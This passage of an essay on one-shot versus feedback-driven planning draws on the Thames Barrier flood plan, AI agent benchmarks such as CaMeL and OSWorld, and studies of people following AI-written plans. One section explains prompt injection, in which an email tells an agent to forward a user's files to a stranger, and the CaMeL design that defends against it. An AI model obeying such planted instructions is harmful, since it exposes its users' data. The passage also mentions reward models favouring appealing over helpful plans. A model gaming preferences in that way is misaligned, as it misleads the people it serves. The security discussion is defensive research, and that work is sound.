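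Measured sea level wouldn't have been enough either. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, or about 10 centimetres in total. The Agency now plans for a rise of 115 centimetres between 1990 and 2100, which would require an average of nearly 13 millimetres a year from 2018 onwards. Most of that rise is still a projection, so the deadlines depend mainly on which projection and model the Agency uses.

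During the review, the Agency adopted the highest sea level scenario from projections published in 2018, along with a higher starting point for measuring the highest regular tides. It also had a new computer model for estimating closures, developed in 2021 and 2022. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, explain that the model simulates many possible futures and accounts for tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of flood forecasts. They report that its results led the Agency to move the upstream deadline from 2065 to 2050.

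The written plan still helped the reviewers. It already contained the closure limit and the wall heights, so they could turn new projections into new dates without reconsidering either. A one-shot plan could go further with a rule such as "every ten years, use the latest official projection to work out when average closures will reach 50, and finish raising the upstream walls before then". This rule would probably have moved the deadline in the right direction, since the Environment Agency had already concluded that the new projection and starting point might require earlier work upstream.

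Applying a similar rule downstream might have been a mistake. The starting point for measuring storm tides turned out to be lower than the original plan assumed, which suggested the first deadline there could be later than 2040. The Agency waited for studies of waves and of how water moves up the estuary during a storm tide, then kept the deadline at 2040.

Other changes had even less to do with triggers. The Agency brought forward the decision about the Barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval. It had originally favoured two options, but kept all the options open after an economic review found that their costs and benefits were now much closer. It also corrected its estimate of the tidal habitat the estuary would lose by 2105, from 1,200 hectares to 598.

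Most of the adaptation therefore came from the review. The Environment Agency both wrote the plan and reviews it, so London has a series of plans, each with a date set for the next. Its experience is not evidence that a one-shot plan can last a century. But other people with the same document and enough expertise could have done the review, so a one-shot plan could use the same structure if the people carrying it out were able to replan. They would also need more time than an emergency allows. The Agency could work slowly because the sea rises slowly, and it published its monitoring results in February 2021 and the updated plan in April 2023.

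A plan with trigger points also needs someone to keep watching for them. The Environment Agency's *Climate change guidance*, an older document, recommends acting on trigger points mainly where someone can take ongoing responsibility for tracking the risk. Otherwise, the best choice may be to build in a safety margin at the start. A safety margin needs no feedback, but the guidance warns that considering only such options would mean spending more money in fewer places.

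London's monitoring continues. In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to the plan's main web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* calls for the next full review to start by 2030. The largest decision, the Barrier's future, still has no trigger that would settle it. Four of the seven options have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. The plan sets a date for the choice and lists what to consider, but leaves the choice to the people who will have the evidence in 2040.

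## AI agents that plan once before acting

Language models can write conditional plans for computer tasks, and researchers can run the plans and count how many succeed. Some early agents planned everything at the start. HuggingGPT, for example, worked out a complete sequence of tasks from the user's request and didn't revise it as results came in, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). Later, agents that choose one action at a time became more common.

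Planning ahead has since attracted new interest for security reasons. An email may contain an instruction for the agent reading it to forward the user's files to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the model that reads the email also chooses the next action. If the planner finishes before the agent reads anything, the email can't add an action to the plan.

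### A program written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a system called CaMeL around this idea and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted in a chat channel and send the summary to Alice. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The planner, a language model that sees only the request and the available tools, writes a short program in a form of Python.
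2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line depends on understanding outside text, such as Bob's article, a second language model reads the text and returns a value, in this case the summary. The second model has no tools, and the planner never sees the value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check where each value came from and who may see it. For example, it can refuse to send a confidential document to an address that came from an untrusted message.

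The program is a conditional plan, which the interpreter and the second model execute together. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without these restrictions. Some successes took more than one planning call, because CaMeL can return an error message to the planner, which then corrects the program.

The loss is small partly because these tasks need only short plans. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo average 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four branches. Nearly 80% of the branch conditions depend only on values inside the program, such as a counter, so the planner can work out the possible cases in advance.

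Some tasks don't suit this design, however good the planner is. If a user writes "do whatever Bob's email asks", the steps are in the email, which the planner can't read. The plan could include a step where another model reads the email and acts on it, but that model would be a live reasoner of the kind Soares describes, and the email could mislead it.

### Planning for a screen the planner never sees

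Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to computer use, in which an agent looks at screenshots and operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing. Computer use is much harder to plan in advance. A tool for sending email always does the same thing, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, which a one-sentence request usually doesn't describe.

In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes the whole plan before the agent takes its first screenshot. Foerster and colleagues instruct the planner to combine three kinds of step:

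1. **Observe:** A second model describes the current screen or lists the elements on it.
2. **Verify:** A model compares this description with a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The result determines which branch the program follows.
3. **Act:** The second model finds the right button or text box, and the program clicks or types there.

One task asks the agent to browse a natural products database and starts on the website drugs.com. GPT-5's plan first tests whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty search page. It has a branch for each, and another that tries a web search if none fits. On a website, the plan looks for the site's own search box, enters a query and tests whether the resulting page is relevant. If it isn't, the plan searches the web. The plan also includes four descriptions of the button that closes a cookie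 notice, in case the second model can't find the button from the first description.

The planner lacked the information that drugs.com lists natural products under a heading for browsing drugs by category. Foerster and colleagues found that planners often left a website too early, sometimes for another database in their training data. The researchers therefore added general advice to the planner's instructions, such as to explore the current site before searching elsewhere.

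The finished plans average 213 lines and 39.7 branches, and about half of a plan's parts go unused in any one run. About 24 of the branches depend on what the second model reports. If each were a yes-or-no test and the executor ran them all, the results could form more than 16 million different sequences. The plans stay short because their branches can rejoin a common path. In the natural products plan, for example, the different opening branches lead to the same instructions for handling cookie notices on the results page.

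To test the branching method, Foerster and colleagues compared CaMeL-NOVA with a simpler version of CaMeL on 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop applications and websites. The simpler version's planner received no advice about observing and verifying, and its plans averaged 11.3 branches. With three attempts at each task, CaMeL-NOVA solved 58.3% and the simpler version 18.3%. With one attempt, the figures were 41.7% and 6.7%. Plans with few tests tended to fail because one early error made all the later steps fail.

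This is good evidence that branches written in advance can work, but the planner had some indirect help from feedback. Foerster and colleagues designed the method after studying which plans had succeeded on OSWorld. Their instructions therefore contain lessons from earlier runs on the same benchmark, even though the planner receives no information from the current run. Success might be lower with programs and websites for which nobody has collected such lessons.

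Results also depend on the quality of the planner. In a small comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 tasks within five attempts, Grok-4 solved ten, and the other seven solved four to six each. Weaker planners left out branches for unexpected screens or lacked a workable strategy for complicated applications. Even with a good plan, a false observation, such as a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, can send the executor down the wrong branch.

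### What several attempts conceal

Foerster and colleagues report that their system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved as an ordinary agent, which sees the screen before each action. CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as the model that reads the screen, solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts. With one attempt it solved 31:

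| Plans tried for each task | 60 tasks UI-TARS had solved | 109 tasks Claude had solved |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.7% | 28.4% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 58.3% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 65.0% | 56.9% |

UI-TARS is a small open-source model for operating computers, and it read the screen in the tests in the first column.

If every task were equally hard and each plan had a 28.4% chance of success, five independent attempts would solve about 81% of the tasks (1 − 0.716⁵). The actual figure is much lower because, for some tasks, nearly every plan the planner writes fails. The second attempt solved 15 of the 78 remaining tasks, while the fifth solved one of the 48 still unsolved.

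The five-attempt figure also depends on knowing which attempt succeeded. OSWorld has a program that checks this, but a person with five untested plans doesn't know which one to use. They could try the plans in turn, checking each result and stopping at the first success. On Foerster and colleagues' figures, this would mean running 350 plans across the 109 tasks, and 288 of those plans would fail.

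Repeated attempts are a form of closed-loop feedback, because the result of one attempt determines whether there is another. The planner doesn't need this feedback, since CaMeL-NOVA writes each plan without access to the results of the others. It could write all five plans at the start and join them into one conditional plan, which would still be a one-shot plan: "Try the first method and test the result. If the test fails, restore the computer to its original state and try the second."

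But the combined plan needs a reliable test of success and a way to undo each failure. CaMeL-NOVA's programs can query the second model to check whether a task is finished, but its answer may be wrong. A test computer is easy to restore, but nobody can take back a payment to a stranger or a dose of medicine. If a first failure can't be undone, the relevant figure is the one for a single attempt.

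### How CaMeL-NOVA compares with an ordinary agent

The two columns above include only tasks that an ordinary agent had already solved, so they can't show whether written plans do better or worse than ordinary agents overall. The ordinary agent scores 100% on these tasks by definition, but it would probably fail some if it tried them again, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the written plans.

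Foerster and colleagues also ran CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS on all the OSWorld tasks that the benchmark can score automatically. They report a success rate of 29.0%, compared with 24.4% for UI-TARS as an ordinary agent. Both figures count another 30 tasks as successes because the benchmark can't score them, and the first allows three attempts at each task while the second allows only one. Leaving out the 30 tasks gives these results:

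| System | Attempts | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS as an ordinary agent | 1 | 60 of 339 | 17.7% |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 1 | 51 of 339 | 15.0% |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 3 | 77 of 339 | 22.7% |

With one attempt each, the written plans did slightly worse than the ordinary agent. But CaMeL-NOVA solved 77 tasks and UI-TARS had solved only 60, so the written plans succeeded on at least 17 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed.

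This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because UI-TARS chose the actions in one system and a different language model wrote the plans in the other. It shows only that a capable planner that never sees the screen can come close to a small model that sees it at every step. Stronger ordinary agents do much better. When Foerster and colleagues limited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 steps, it solved 109 of the 339 tasks (32.2%). Its published OSWorld score with 50 steps is 58.1%.

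Foerster and colleagues' comparison of CaMeL-NOVA with Fides gives a better idea of what extra planning calls add. CaMeL-NOVA makes one planning call per attempt, while Fides, a security system, calls the planner again before every step but hides most of what the agent has seen. In the version of Fides they adapted for computer use, the planner receives the results of checks such as "a cookie notice is visible", but not the screen. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, this version solved 33.3% with one attempt and 66.7% with five. CaMeL-NOVA solved 41.7% with one attempt and 65.0% with five.

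A difference of five tasks out of 60 on the first attempt could be due to chance, but Fides's extra calls brought no clear benefit. This is roughly what planning theory predicts, because the Fides planner mainly learns the results of tests, and CaMeL-NOVA's plans already contain a branch for each result. The repeated calls also used many more tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. On a set of 17 tasks, Fides used about 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, while CaMeL-NOVA used about twice as many.

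### Answering questions with a whole plan or one step at a time

Otani and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by giving a full-horizon planner and a single-step planner the same model, tools and examples. They used about 2,000 questions that require several searches of a structured database, and another 1,000 that combine one to five questions about Wikipedia articles. They tested four models and ran each configuration three times.

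The two methods were usually about equally accurate. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the difference was less than four percentage points. This selection includes the largest difference in each direction:

| Questions | Model | Full-horizon accuracy | Single-step accuracy | Input tokens, single-step relative to full-horizon |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KQA Pro | GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 4.6 times |
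| GrailQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5% | 72.6% | 2.0 times |
| WebQSP | Qwen3-235B | 78.0% | 78.4% | 3.1 times |
| GraphQ | Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 3.5 times |
| Combined HotpotQA | Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4 times |

The first four datasets use structured databases, and the last uses Wikipedia. The single-step planner needs more input because it rereads the instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of earlier steps before every call.

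These results don't show that one planning call is enough, because the full-horizon agent could replan up to eight times for each question. Otani and colleagues think full-horizon planning may have looked fragile in earlier studies because those studies didn't allow recovery. Otani and colleagues' results support planning ahead and replanning after a failure, which requires the planner to remain available.

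How an agent replans can also matter more than how often. On GraphQ, the single-step agent using Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 35.8% of questions, while the full-horizon agent almost never did. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing the rest of the plan makes the model more likely to try a new approach instead of repeating the failed step. When they made the search tool for the Wikipedia questions less reliable, Gemini's accuracy fell by 19 points with single-step planning and by 6.5 points with full-horizon planning.

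Database questions suit planning ahead because the database doesn't change while the agent works, the planner has a description of every tool, and a failed search usually wastes only a little time. Otani and colleagues accept that single-step planning may be better for exploration or in very uncertain environments.

### When the rules are known

An even simpler setting has no uncertainty. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 planning problems with complete rules. Some involved stacking blocks or delivering packages. Others involved assigning patients to hospital beds, where the plan had to account for the dirty bed left after each discharge. Every action had one predictable effect, and a program could check every step against a formal model of the problem.

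In one version of the test, the model wrote a complete plan before acting. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could check the current state at any time. In both versions, the model failed if it took an action that broke the rules. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, solved 77.5% of the solvable problems with its best method for planning ahead, but only 40% when acting step by step. The other three also did worse step by step.

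Access to feedback can't be the cause of this drop, because an agent that acts step by step could always read the problem, write a complete plan and carry it out without looking at anything else. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that such an agent would do at least as well as the advance planner. The agents in the test instead committed to actions before they had a complete plan. They also rarely used the available feedback, checking the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

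The result therefore shows how badly a model can use feedback, but it doesn't show that feedback is harmful. All four were older models that don't reason at length before answering, and the test ran each method only once on each problem. If the environment had reported illegal actions instead of ending the run, the agents could have corrected some of their mistakes.

Ten of the 50 problems had no solution. Models that planned ahead correctly reported this in only 22 of 240 attempts. Soares's first possible ending, in which an oracle reports that it found no plan, depends on an ability that these models mostly lacked. People who ask such a model to solve an impossible problem are more likely to get a plan that looks complete but fails.

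### When actions can go wrong

Robots face more uncertainty, because an object can slip or end up slightly out of place. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), Ge, Zhou and colleagues compared two ways for a model to control a simulated two-armed robot. The model could write a complete program in advance, which then ran without the model's involvement, or it could call one tool at a time and look at the result before choosing the next call. Both methods used the same tools, such as one for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

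They tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of 2026. Each attempted five tasks five times with each method. The table combines the two models' results:

| Task | Successes with a program written in advance | Successes when deciding after each call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fold clothes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
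| Swap blocks | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stack blocks | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Total** | **12 of 50** | **28 of 50** |

Deciding after each call raised the success rate from 24% to 56%. Half of that difference comes from the block-swapping task, and two more successes out of ten on each of the other tasks is weak evidence by itself. Ge and colleagues were also testing their own system, which relies on decisions after each call. But the comparison uses current models and gives both methods the same tools, so of these tests it comes closest to directly measuring what a planner loses by not seeing what happens.

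Planning in advance didn't reliably save time either. GPT-6 Astra took 7.0 minutes on average with a program and 9.4 minutes when deciding after each call, while Claude Opus 5.5 took 15.1 minutes with a program and 13.4 without one. Writing a program that anticipates problems takes time, even if the problems never occur.

Even a short period without feedback can do harm. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, compared agents that choose one action at a time with agents that write up to five actions, carry them all out and then look at the results. They used two sets of text-based tasks, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and a set of household tasks with images, EB-Habitat. Writing several actions at once used 38% to 57% as many tokens, after weighting them by price, but lowered the average score:

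| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One action at a time | 88.8 | 89.4 | 66.9 |
| Up to five actions without checking | 83.6 | 82.6 | 56.6 |
| Up to five actions, checking each result against an expectation | 88.6 | 88.9 | 67.8 |

In the third method, the model also writes down the expected result of each action, such as a cup being in the oven. If the agent then reports that the oven is closed, a checking program detects the mismatch, discards the remaining actions and calls the planner again. This recovered nearly all of the lost performance on the text tasks and all of it on the household tasks. Replanning only after an explicit error message scored 3.7 and 5.2 points lower than checking expected results in two of the text-based tests.

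A one-shot plan could contain the same expectations, but the method also needs a planner that can respond when observations don't match them. Observations matched expectations about 67% of the time in the text tasks and only 29% of the time in the household tasks. A plan for a household robot would therefore need branches for a large share of its steps, or an executor that could repair the plan.

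### When information is hidden

An agent may also have to act before it knows important facts about its surroundings. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using two kinds of task. In one, the agent has to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. In the other, it has to find a household object and move it to another room.

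One study compared cautious planners with bold ones. A cautious planner relies only on what it has observed, so it may plan no further than the next unexplored room. A bold planner guesses the missing facts and plans all the way to the goal. If an action fails, it makes a new plan. The two kinds of planner solved similar numbers of problems, but the bold ones usually made many more failed attempts.

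The bold approach was more efficient when planners knew what was likely. Huang and colleagues gave some planners statistics about the building, such as that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time. With these statistics, bold planners called the language model about 40% fewer times than cautious ones. Without them, the bold planners were mostly guessing, and planning all the way to the goal saved few calls.

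The models tended to treat likely facts as certain. Huang and colleagues' bold planner writes a single sequence of actions based on its guesses and replans when they are wrong. A conditional plan could instead include a test for the door and a branch for the other 14% of cases. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how well a language model could do if it planned for both possibilities from the start.

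### When the agent has to discover the rules

In all of these tests, the planner has at least rough information about its environment, such as what a web browser is, what its tools do and what the user wants. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes most of this information. It consists of small computer games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games.

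ARC-AGI-3 scores show how quickly models have improved at learning a game's rules as they play. They don't measure one-shot plans, because the agent sees the result of every action. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the games, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier steps.

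The models that scored less than 1% in March also saw the result of every action, so feedback is useful only to an agent that can interpret it. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra suggest that managing the record of earlier steps also matters.

A one-shot plan for such a game could begin with general instructions, such as "press each button once and note what changes". But unless the planner can list the rules the game might have, the next instruction has to be something like "work out the rules from what you have seen", which only an agent that can reason during the game could follow. The natural products plan needs no such instruction because GPT-5 already knew how websites generally work, even though it couldn't see the one on the screen.

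## How well people carry out AI-written plans

When people carry out a plan, they may misread a step, skip it or find a better way to do it, so the outcome may not reflect the quality of the plan. A few studies have measured how well people carry out AI-written plans, but in most of them people could go back to the AI whenever they liked. Those studies show how well people use an AI's ongoing help, so they can't show what people lose when the AI gets no feedback after writing the plan.

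### Following a plan one step at a time

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing people with one-shot plans. It used 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions that take several steps to answer. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote the plans, two for each question. A typical plan had about three steps and didn't reveal the answer. For the question "Where was the first tsar born?", the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

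The 126 participants received one of the two plans at random and saw one step at a time. They had a calculator for the maths problems, a search tool for the trivia questions, and three minutes per question. They could try again after a wrong answer, but only the first answer counted towards their accuracy. Altogether they carried out plans 4,388 times.

Participants saw the result of every search and calculation, but they couldn't ask the AI what a step meant or tell it that a search had failed, so the AI received no feedback. They could skip a question or write their own plan. A third of them could also switch to the other AI-written plan, though they often didn't.

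People who followed an AI-written plan were usually faster and more accurate than people who wrote their own. However, participants chose when to do without an AI-written plan, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also became faster and more accurate as they answered more questions, which suggests that how well people follow plans depends partly on practice.

### Plans people like and plans that help

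Before starting a question, two-thirds of the participants saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them more. Their choice had no effect on which plan they received, so Balepur and colleagues could compare the plans people liked with the plans that worked. The researchers rated each plan by how often and how quickly people reached the right answer with it, adjusting for their skill.

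They then checked how well several methods identified the more helpful plan in each pair. One method used reward models, which are programs that score an AI's answers, usually after training on people's preferences. Developers use these scores to train language models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Method of picking the more helpful plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choose the plan most participants preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
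| Ask GPT-4o which plan would help people more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Use a reward model (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Choose the plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 questions of each kind, guessing would give a figure between about 42% and 58% in 19 cases out of 20. The participants' preferences were therefore not detectably better than guessing in this study. The last row shows that testing a plan on an AI agent is also a weak way to predict whether it will work for people.

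Some of the disagreement comes from measurement error, because fewer than ten people on average tried each plan. If one plan leads to the right answer 80% of the time and another 60%, and eight people try each, the better plan scores higher only about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Even a perfect judge would then seem wrong on about one pair in five. But participants also did about equally well whether they received the plan they had preferred or the one they had rejected, and that result doesn't depend on rating individual plans.

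People seem to have judged the plans partly by their appearance. They preferred plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. A few such features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences, but at most about 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped them.

People sometimes missed flaws in the plans they preferred. For example, one question asked for a notable work by the film director Andrew Stanton. Most participants preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" to one that told them to find his major films, but accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. Five people searched for "biggest box office hit" and got the irrelevant page for *John Carter*.

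Another question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged. Both plans were correct, but one used season totals and divided at the end, while the other divided first to get smaller, single-game numbers. Most participants preferred the plan with season totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer, compared with 100% of those who used the other.

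Anyone who reviews an AI-written plan before carrying it out has to make the same kind of judgement. Experts with a month to study a plan would probably do better than volunteers with a trivia question, but more study might not reveal the problem in the Stanton example. The plan's wording caused trouble only when someone typed it into a particular search engine, which a trial run would have exposed immediately.

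If developers reward a model for plans that people like, it may learn to write attractive plans rather than useful ones. Balepur and colleagues argue that reward models already favour plans people like over plans that help. Their trivia results support this, since all six reward models predicted people's preferences better than they predicted which plans helped. The maths results are mixed, with two models better at predicting preferences, two better at predicting helpfulness, and two equally good at both.

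### Correct steps carried out badly

Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts, some by people and others by the GPT-4o agent, that used the least helpful plans. For both, the most common problem was a correct step carried out badly. In one example, a step was to multiply the number of letters in Jessica's name by the cost of each bracelet. The participant counted six letters instead of seven and got 12 instead of 14.

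Other failures involved unclear instructions. One step told participants to subtract one number from another "to find" the number of spots on an animal's sides. The plan required two calculations here, but participants read the step as one. A few more words would have made it clear, but participants couldn't ask for clarification.

The researchers had checked the plans by hand before the study, so wrong steps may be more common in unchecked plans. They also had to infer the cause of each failure from the participant's searches, calculations and intermediate answers. Even so, the result suggests that a planner can improve a plan without making it more correct, by choosing steps that are hard to get wrong, as in the basketball plan with the smaller numbers.

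The effect of a plan's length and complexity depends on who carries it out. The maths plans that best separated skilled participants from less skilled ones tended to be long, while the trivia plans that did so had unusual or complicated steps. For trivia, plans with fewer and shorter steps were more helpful overall. Written contingencies may therefore make a plan harder for people to use. A computer can easily skip an unused branch, but a person has to read it, or at least work out that it doesn't apply.

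These tasks took three minutes, and nothing changed while people worked on them. The study therefore tests whether people can follow a short plan, but it provides little evidence about how they would adapt a long one to events the planner didn't foresee.

### When people can keep asking

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured how AI advice affected the revenues and profits of small business owners in Kenya. The experiment ran in 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

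The researchers recruited 640 owners, whose businesses included restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. They randomly gave about half the owners an assistant on WhatsApp, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The others received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. All the owners reported their revenues and profits in three surveys before the experiment and up to four afterwards.

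Owners with the assistant could consult it as often as they liked, about anything. They sent 17 messages each on average, although 47 of the 322 never used it. Because they could report that a suggestion had failed and ask for another, the experiment tests how well people choose and apply an AI's advice, not how well they manage when they can't report back to it.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on business performance. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners with weaker businesses and may have raised it by more than 15% for owners with stronger ones. The gain is less certain because the stronger businesses' results varied more.

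Neither the owners' questions nor the assistant's advice seems to explain the difference. Otis and colleagues trained a program to tell from an owner's messages whether the business had been weak or strong, and it did no better than guessing. The assistant also gave both groups similar advice. But owners of weaker businesses were more likely to cut prices or spend on advertising. About 39% of those without the assistant mentioned doing one of these things, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses made changes that suited their situation. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

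This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers developed it after seeing the data and it depends on how owners described their changes. Still, it suggests a limit to what continued access to a planner can achieve. The assistant's only information about each business came from its owner's messages. If an owner doesn't realize that a price cut is losing money, they may never report it, and the planner has no more information than it would have had after a single planning call.

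Advice also leaves people to decide which suggestions to follow and in what order, while a plan makes many of those decisions for them. A plan might have protected the weaker owners from poor choices, or committed them to a price cut they would otherwise have avoided. The experiment can't show which would have happened.

Later research doesn't yet show whether the result holds for newer models. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of research up to March 2026, describes an Argentine trial with the opposite pattern. In the trial, 1,174 adults worked on a business problem with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. People with more education outscored people with less by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant, but by only 0.14 with it. The trial isn't a replication, though, because its participants only had to solve a set problem, whereas the Kenyan owners had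 to choose which problem to tackle and then live with the results.

Two trials now under way are closer to the Kenyan experiment. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial that gives entrepreneurs in Kampala a customized language model as a mentor. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) describes the other, which will conduct its final survey in 2027. David Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people who lack the expertise to use AI advice well.

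AI assistance also made no clear difference in a randomized trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of participants with AI help (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

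A trial this size can miss even a large effect when so few people succeed. If AI help doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of planner feedback, because participants had AI assistance during the work rather than a single plan written beforehand.

### What people write for a colleague and for an AI

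People may carry out instructions better if the writer has a good idea of what the reader can work out alone. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied the reverse case by asking people to write instructions for an AI. The 16 participants were software engineers, researchers and designers with a lot of experience using AI at work. Each chose a months-long project and described it once for a new human colleague and once for an AI.

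Participants' instructions averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI. They gave the colleague a goal, explained why it mattered and left the method fairly open, much like the statement of purpose in the vaccination example. For the AI, they specified the exact output they wanted, and half of them listed the sources it should use. Petridis and colleagues call the first kind of instructions a "compass" and the second "railway tracks".

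One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated system that was very hard to maintain. He expected a human colleague to know without being told that the project needed something simple. Another participant feared that the AI would "steamroll right ahead" when it was unsure. Around half of the participants therefore told the AI when to stop and check in, for example every day or before starting a literature search.

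Nobody carried out these instructions, so the study shows what experienced users believe about AI systems, not which style works better. The project would take several months, and participants didn't try to write a one-shot plan for either the AI or the colleague. Their documents assumed that they would stay in touch with whoever did the work. Even one of the shorter documents for a colleague proposed a meeting in two weeks.

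An AI that writes for people would have to reverse some of these habits. Participants were happy to give an AI a huge amount of background material, but thought that giving a colleague as much would be useless and rude. A planner that can write 200 branches in a few minutes has to account for the person who must find the right one while dealing with a problem.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares different kinds of plan in a task where things go wrong. That would take an experiment in which similar people do the same task with different instructions. Suppose the task is to cook lunch for 60 people in an unfamiliar kitchen, with a fixed budget and a fixed serving time. The same AI receives the same description of the task and writes all the documents. Researchers then randomly assign cooks to four groups:

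| Group | What the cook receives | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | A list of steps | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| Branching plan | The same steps, with tests and a response to each result | Against the fixed plan: the value of contingencies written in advance |
| Purpose with limits | The aim, the reasons behind the main choices, and the limits on cost and safety | Against the branching plan: whether people's own replanning can replace written branches |
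| Continued access | The branching plan, and the AI to consult at any time | Against the branching plan: the value of feedback to the planner |

The researchers would choose a set of surprises before the AI writes the plans, keep them secret from it, and record which ones each plan covers. An oven might fail, which a careful planner would probably anticipate. A supplier might deliver dried beans instead of tinned ones, which the plan may not cover but an experienced cook can handle. The hardest surprise would involve a step whose reason isn't obvious. For example, the cook might be meant to run the ovens and kettles at different times because the wiring can't supply them all at once. A cook who is running late would be tempted to switch everything on, and would know not to only if the plan included the reason.

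Some cooks in each group should face no surprises. Their results would show whether branches make a plan harder to follow when nobody needs them. The researchers should also record how experienced each cook is, since the Kenyan results suggest that the instructions that work best for skilled people may work badly for beginners.

When cooks keep access to the AI, it can respond to events and also explain sentences they don't understand. To separate these two benefits, a fifth group could get the branching plan and a helper who will explain its wording but won't suggest changes. The AI should also have the same total computing for every group. Otherwise the group with continued access might do better simply because the AI had spent longer on its problems.

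Success would mean serving a safe meal on time and within budget, as judged by someone who doesn't know which instructions the cook had. If 60% of cooks succeed with one kind of plan and 75% with another, the researchers would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% would take about 350 per group. Many people must also be able to complete the task, or the result will depend on a handful of successes, as it did in the laboratory trial.

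The three views of one-shot plans predict different results when a surprise falls outside the written branches. If the planner has to see what happens, the group with continued access to the planner should do much better than the others. If people can do the replanning, the group told the purpose and limits should do nearly as well. Those who favour written rules would expect such surprises to be rare enough that the group with the branching plan does almost as well overall. Planning lunch for 60 is far easier than anything Soares has in mind, so a single experiment couldn't settle the argument, but researchers could repeat it with harder tasks and see whether the advantage of continued access grows.

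## Whether the plan's aim survives and who can still change it

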